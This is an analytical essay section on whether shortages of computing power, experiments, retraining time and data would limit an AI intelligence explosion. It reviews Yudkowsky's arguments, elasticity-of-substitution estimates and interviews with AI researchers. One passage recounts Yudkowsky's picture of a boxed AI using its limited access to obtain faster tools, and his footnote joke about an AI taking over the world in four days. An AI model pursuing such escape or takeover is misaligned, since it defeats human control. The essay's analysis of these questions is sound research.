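Research needs equipment and time as well as thought. If equipment or time runs short, a machine that thinks far better than we do may improve itself hardly any faster. In 2013, Yudkowsky took up this problem by asking how much progress faster thinking would bring.

### Serial steps and slow equipment

Yudkowsky ranked having faster minds above having more of them because some discoveries can only be made after others. Nobody could have invented the transistor before someone discovered electricity. He pointed out that Intel could have hired twice as many researchers but hadn't, and inferred that its most valuable discoveries depended on others it had yet to make.

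Computers can perform many sequential steps in a short time. A neuron fires about a hundred times a second, so whatever a brain does in one second takes at most about a hundred sequential steps. Yudkowsky imagines a conversation that lasts 150,000 years, with one remark every five seconds, which would contain about a trillion remarks. A 2013 processor performed a hundred times as many steps in a day, although each step was very simple.

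Faster thinking doesn't make a particle accelerator any quicker to build. Yudkowsky grants that there is no obvious way for faster physicists to speed up high-energy physics, and that astronomers who thought twice as fast might still be held back by limited telescope time. Pure mathematics is at the other extreme, since it needs almost nothing but thought.

He argues that most research is closer to mathematics in this respect, because most laboratories close at night. Astronomers and particle physicists schedule every minute on their instruments, but if a laboratory's equipment sits idle while the staff sleep, its research must be limited by thinking rather than by equipment. He adds that nobody has had much reason to build faster instruments while research is limited by the speed of human thought, and that investment would move to instruments if they became the limit.

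The observation about closing time is good, but it supports only a modest speed-up. If the staff use the equipment for eight hours a day, researchers who never slept could at most triple its use. Any further gain would have to come from better equipment or from learning more from each experiment. AI research has less idle time to use, because its main instrument is a large computer and a three-month training run already continues overnight.

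Yudkowsky concedes that building new sensors and manipulators takes much longer than rewriting a program. This lag might act like the delayed neutrons in a reactor and prevent the fastest kind of growth, but he still expects the total delay to look short from outside. He pictures the AI as a whole civilization thinking at high speed in a box with slow internet access. It would extract everything it could from existing data and use what access it had to get faster tools. In a footnote, he jokes that an AI that took over the world in four days might complain of having waited 20,000 subjective years for its custom-made proteins. Such an AI would think nearly two million times as fast as a person, and the length of its takeover would depend mostly on how quickly the laboratory delivered the proteins.

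### Substitutes, complements and σ

Economists would ask whether more thinking can make up for a lack of equipment. Two inputs are substitutes if more of one can largely replace the other, as gas and electricity can in heating a house. They are complements if each is of little use without the other. Vans and drivers are complements, so a delivery firm with ten of each gains little from hiring ten more drivers.

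The two inputs to AI research are thinking and computing power for experiments. Better thinking may substitute for computing power, because cleverer researchers can choose better experiments and learn more from small ones. But the two may also be complements, because researchers eventually have to test each idea on a large computer.

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures where a pair of inputs falls between these extremes. If computing power becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to wages, a company that minimises its costs will use about σ per cent more of it per researcher. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. If σ is zero, the company needs them in fixed proportions. The usual formula is

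Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Y is research output, K is computing power, L is labour, and α is the weight on computing power. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^α × L^(1 − α). The table shows the factor by which output rises when labour multiplies and computing power stays fixed, with α at one half.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Ceiling |
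|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | 250,500 | none |

With σ below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and output approaches a ceiling that only more computing power can raise. The value 0.71 in the table is close to an estimate of σ for labour and capital in American manufacturing. The research group Epoch AI used that estimate to argue that an explosion driven by software alone would soon fizzle out. If the estimate applied to AI research, even an unlimited number of automated researchers would speed up progress less than sixfold.

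### Evidence from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the choices of companies that do AI research. They collected data on staff, wages, computing prices and training runs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each for one company in one year. They assumed that each company picks the cheapest mix of inputs for the research it wants to do, so its response to a change in prices shows how easily one input replaces the other.

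They estimated σ in two ways. The simpler one measures computing power by the number of operations. Operations became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade, and the companies bought so many more that computing took a larger share of their spending. Buyers behave this way when computing and labor are substitutes. The estimate of σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, a company uses six times as much computing power per employee when its relative price halves.

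The other version counts experiments at nearly the scale of the largest current models. If a company trains a model ten times as large as its last one, the same research computers can run only a tenth as many experiments at the new scale. Training runs grew so quickly that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, even though each operation got cheaper. The companies still spent a larger share of their money on these experiments, as people do when something they can't replace gets more expensive. The estimate of σ is −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labor and experiments are needed in fixed proportions.

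The same spending history therefore supports opposite conclusions, depending on what researchers need computers for. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires only that λ be greater than β, as in the previous section. If σ is below 1, growth can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as knowledge grows. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, since human researchers alone would then be enough to cause an explosion.

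If σ is exactly 1, extra thinking always helps, but only in proportion to its share of research. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* estimates that AI companies spend about two thirds of their research money on computing. The returns to research then fall to a third of their earlier value. For language models, the central estimate drops from 1.89 to 0.63, well below the threshold.

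The data behind both estimates of σ are weak. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing power, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Under this assumption, every company could run the same number of frontier experiments every year. They acknowledge that their second estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

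The ratio is also in doubt. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that 90 per cent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs. That is a ratio of nine to one rather than one to three, though the two sources may separate experiments from training differently. A constant error in the ratio would not affect σ, but a change in the ratio over the decade would.

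The estimate of 2.58 is also less secure than it looks. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing power differently, σ came out at 0.89, on the other side of the threshold, although they write that all their checks gave qualitatively similar results. Both results are better read as illustrations of what the answer depends on than as measurements.

### Do the experiments have to be large?

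A few months earlier, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, had argued against borrowing σ from manufacturing. The manufacturing estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two. An intelligence explosion would multiply that ratio many thousands of times, and nobody has tested the formula over such a range. The estimates also describe the effect of hiring more workers, not cleverer ones. Eight AI researchers, asked to guess how much faster AI would progress if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee, gave a median answer of six times.

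Forethought also finds the ceilings implausibly low, because a company with unlimited superhuman researchers could improve every part of its software, design better experiments and stop failing ones early. It considers a ceiling below ten implausible and one below 30 somewhat so, which suggests that σ is between 0.83 and 1. But these figures assume that α is one half, a choice Forethought treats as less important. If α is two thirds, the share of spending that Ho and Whitfill estimate, the ceiling for a σ of 0.83 falls from 32 to 7.6, and the ceiling for a σ of 0.71 falls from 5.7 to 2.8. One would then have to either assume a higher σ to keep the ceiling above 30, or keep the estimates of σ and accept a lower ceiling.

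Forethought's best argument is that AI progress didn't slow down over ten years in which the number of near-frontier experiments that anyone could run fell. The number fell because the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of computing power for AI. If progress depended on that number, it should have slowed down, so researchers must have learned a good deal from experiments that were small by the standards of the day.

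This counts against fixed proportions, but it doesn't show that small experiments will always be enough. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson says the main disagreement is over whether algorithmic improvements found in small models carry over to large ones. Innovations that save the most computing power in very large training runs dominated Gundlach and colleagues' estimate. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes these innovations as a computing bottleneck that earlier analyses ignored. A method that is useful only at large scale is hard to discover with a small computer, even for a very clever researcher.

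Even allowing for this bottleneck, Forethought tentatively puts the chance of a software explosion at 10 to 40 per cent. It defines this as software improvements equivalent to at least a 100,000-fold increase in training computing power within a year, with no new hardware. The model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* omits the bottleneck, because it includes the computing power that runs automated researchers but not the computing power their experiments use. Its finding that both returns exceed the threshold in 49 per cent of simulations therefore assumes that experiments are not the limit.

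In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Whitfill, Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone knows the right formula for combining people, AI systems and experiments. They propose instead to measure how much research speeds up when AI gets slightly better, which reflects whatever bottlenecks exist at the time. On their rough calculation, progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point rise on an index of AI capabilities made research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimate that the actual figure since the launch of coding agents is about 9 per cent, and they think it has been rising. The estimate is uncertain because it relies on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, but it avoids guessing σ across a range that nobody has observed.

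We can't infer from such a measurement how long an acceleration would last. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with some parts of model training than with others, which could produce a temporary "growth spurt". Suppose training requires two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces the computing power that process needs to zero, total efficiency only doubles. Progress then stalls until AI can improve the other process.

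To get better evidence, Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers computing budgets of random sizes and seeing how much each group discovers. This would show directly whether people can find good algorithms with small computers, although Ho and Whitfill admit that testing the results at the largest scale would take the resources of a leading company.

### Does retraining set a minimum length for each round?

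Even a company with plenty of computers has to wait for its training runs to finish. Suppose a round of improvement takes nine months of research and three months of training. Instant research would cut the round from twelve months to three, and no increase in intelligence would cut it further.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) takes three months as the typical length of a leading training run but argues that it isn't a fixed minimum. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can train a better model in the same time or an equally good one in half the time. On Forethought's central estimate, software must double about five times before the pace of research doubles. Halving the training time as well takes one more doubling, so the loop needs six doublings instead of five and accelerates about 20 per cent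 more slowly. Retraining matters more when acceleration would otherwise be very fast, because a loop that would have needed only one doubling then needs two.

This calculation assumes that training runs have already been getting shorter as research has sped up. Forethought also simulated a loop that starts suddenly, with research about ten times as fast as today and an AI that took 100 days to train. Software improved without limit within about five months when the simulation left out retraining, but took about 16 months when it was included. When the first run lasted 30 days, retraining roughly doubled the time instead of tripling it. Forethought concludes that an explosion in under ten months is unlikely unless runs become much shorter beforehand or AI can gain a great deal from changes that need no retraining, such as better tools.

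Training runs can't keep getting shorter forever. Halving a 100-day run ten times would cut it to less than two and a half hours, but training steps depend on one another, so extra computers can't do them all at once. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* expects training time to reach a limit, which would rule out growth to infinity but not a long period of very fast growth. The need to retrain is therefore a fairly good reason to doubt an explosion that lasts only days or weeks, but a weak reason to doubt that one will happen at all.

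### What AI researchers expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025, asking what might hold back automated research. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had done so before, and nine were academics. The rest came from other companies and nonprofits.

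Possible limits on automated research came up in sixteen of the interviews, with computing power mentioned in eleven and data in five. Some of those who mentioned computing power saw it as an engineering problem that more investment could solve, while others thought physical limits might prevent explosive growth. One company researcher expected human time to stop being a major constraint once models could evaluate their own answers.

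Fifteen participants distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected the first to be harder to automate. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones. A system that can't judge its ideas by thinking about them has to test more of them in experiments, which would make computing power scarcer.

People at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers said they had themselves seen earlier objections fail. Sceptics replied that companies have to impress investors. Only two of the 25 people clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

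The reasons participants gave in the study are more useful than the counts of how many gave them. Fewer than one in seven of the people invited took part, ten of the 25 participants came through personal contacts or recommendations, and a single author identified the themes. A limit that eleven people mention isn't necessarily stronger than one that five mention. The interviews also took place more than a year ago, so the participants' views on what is difficult for AI may be out of date.

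Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that a shortage of data would slow an explosion without stopping it. Companies now improve their training data with help from human experts, who can't supply examples of work better than their own. AI would have to produce better examples itself. It can already do this in some areas by trial and error, but that takes time.

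### Which limits the works of 2010 to 2014 formalised

None of the three works has a separate term for experiments, equipment or waiting time. Chalmers's induction leaves out time and resources, and he discusses shortages in prose, mostly as possible defeaters.

Yudkowsky discusses the most limits. His distinction between prompt and delayed reinvestment comes close to a formal treatment of waiting, but he never writes an equation for a mind that mixes the two. He also has no equivalent of σ, though his remarks about astronomers and telescopes describe complements.

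Bostrom's equation counts anything that makes improvement harder as recalcitrance, so it can accommodate all of these limits but can't distinguish a shortage of computers from a shortage of ideas. He discusses hardware separately, in words, mainly as an overhang that would speed up takeoff. His formula for optimization power also adds the efforts of the machine, its developers and the outside world, which treats them as perfect substitutes. If the machine still needed people for a small but essential part of the work, total effort after the crossover would grow much more slowly than his sum implies.
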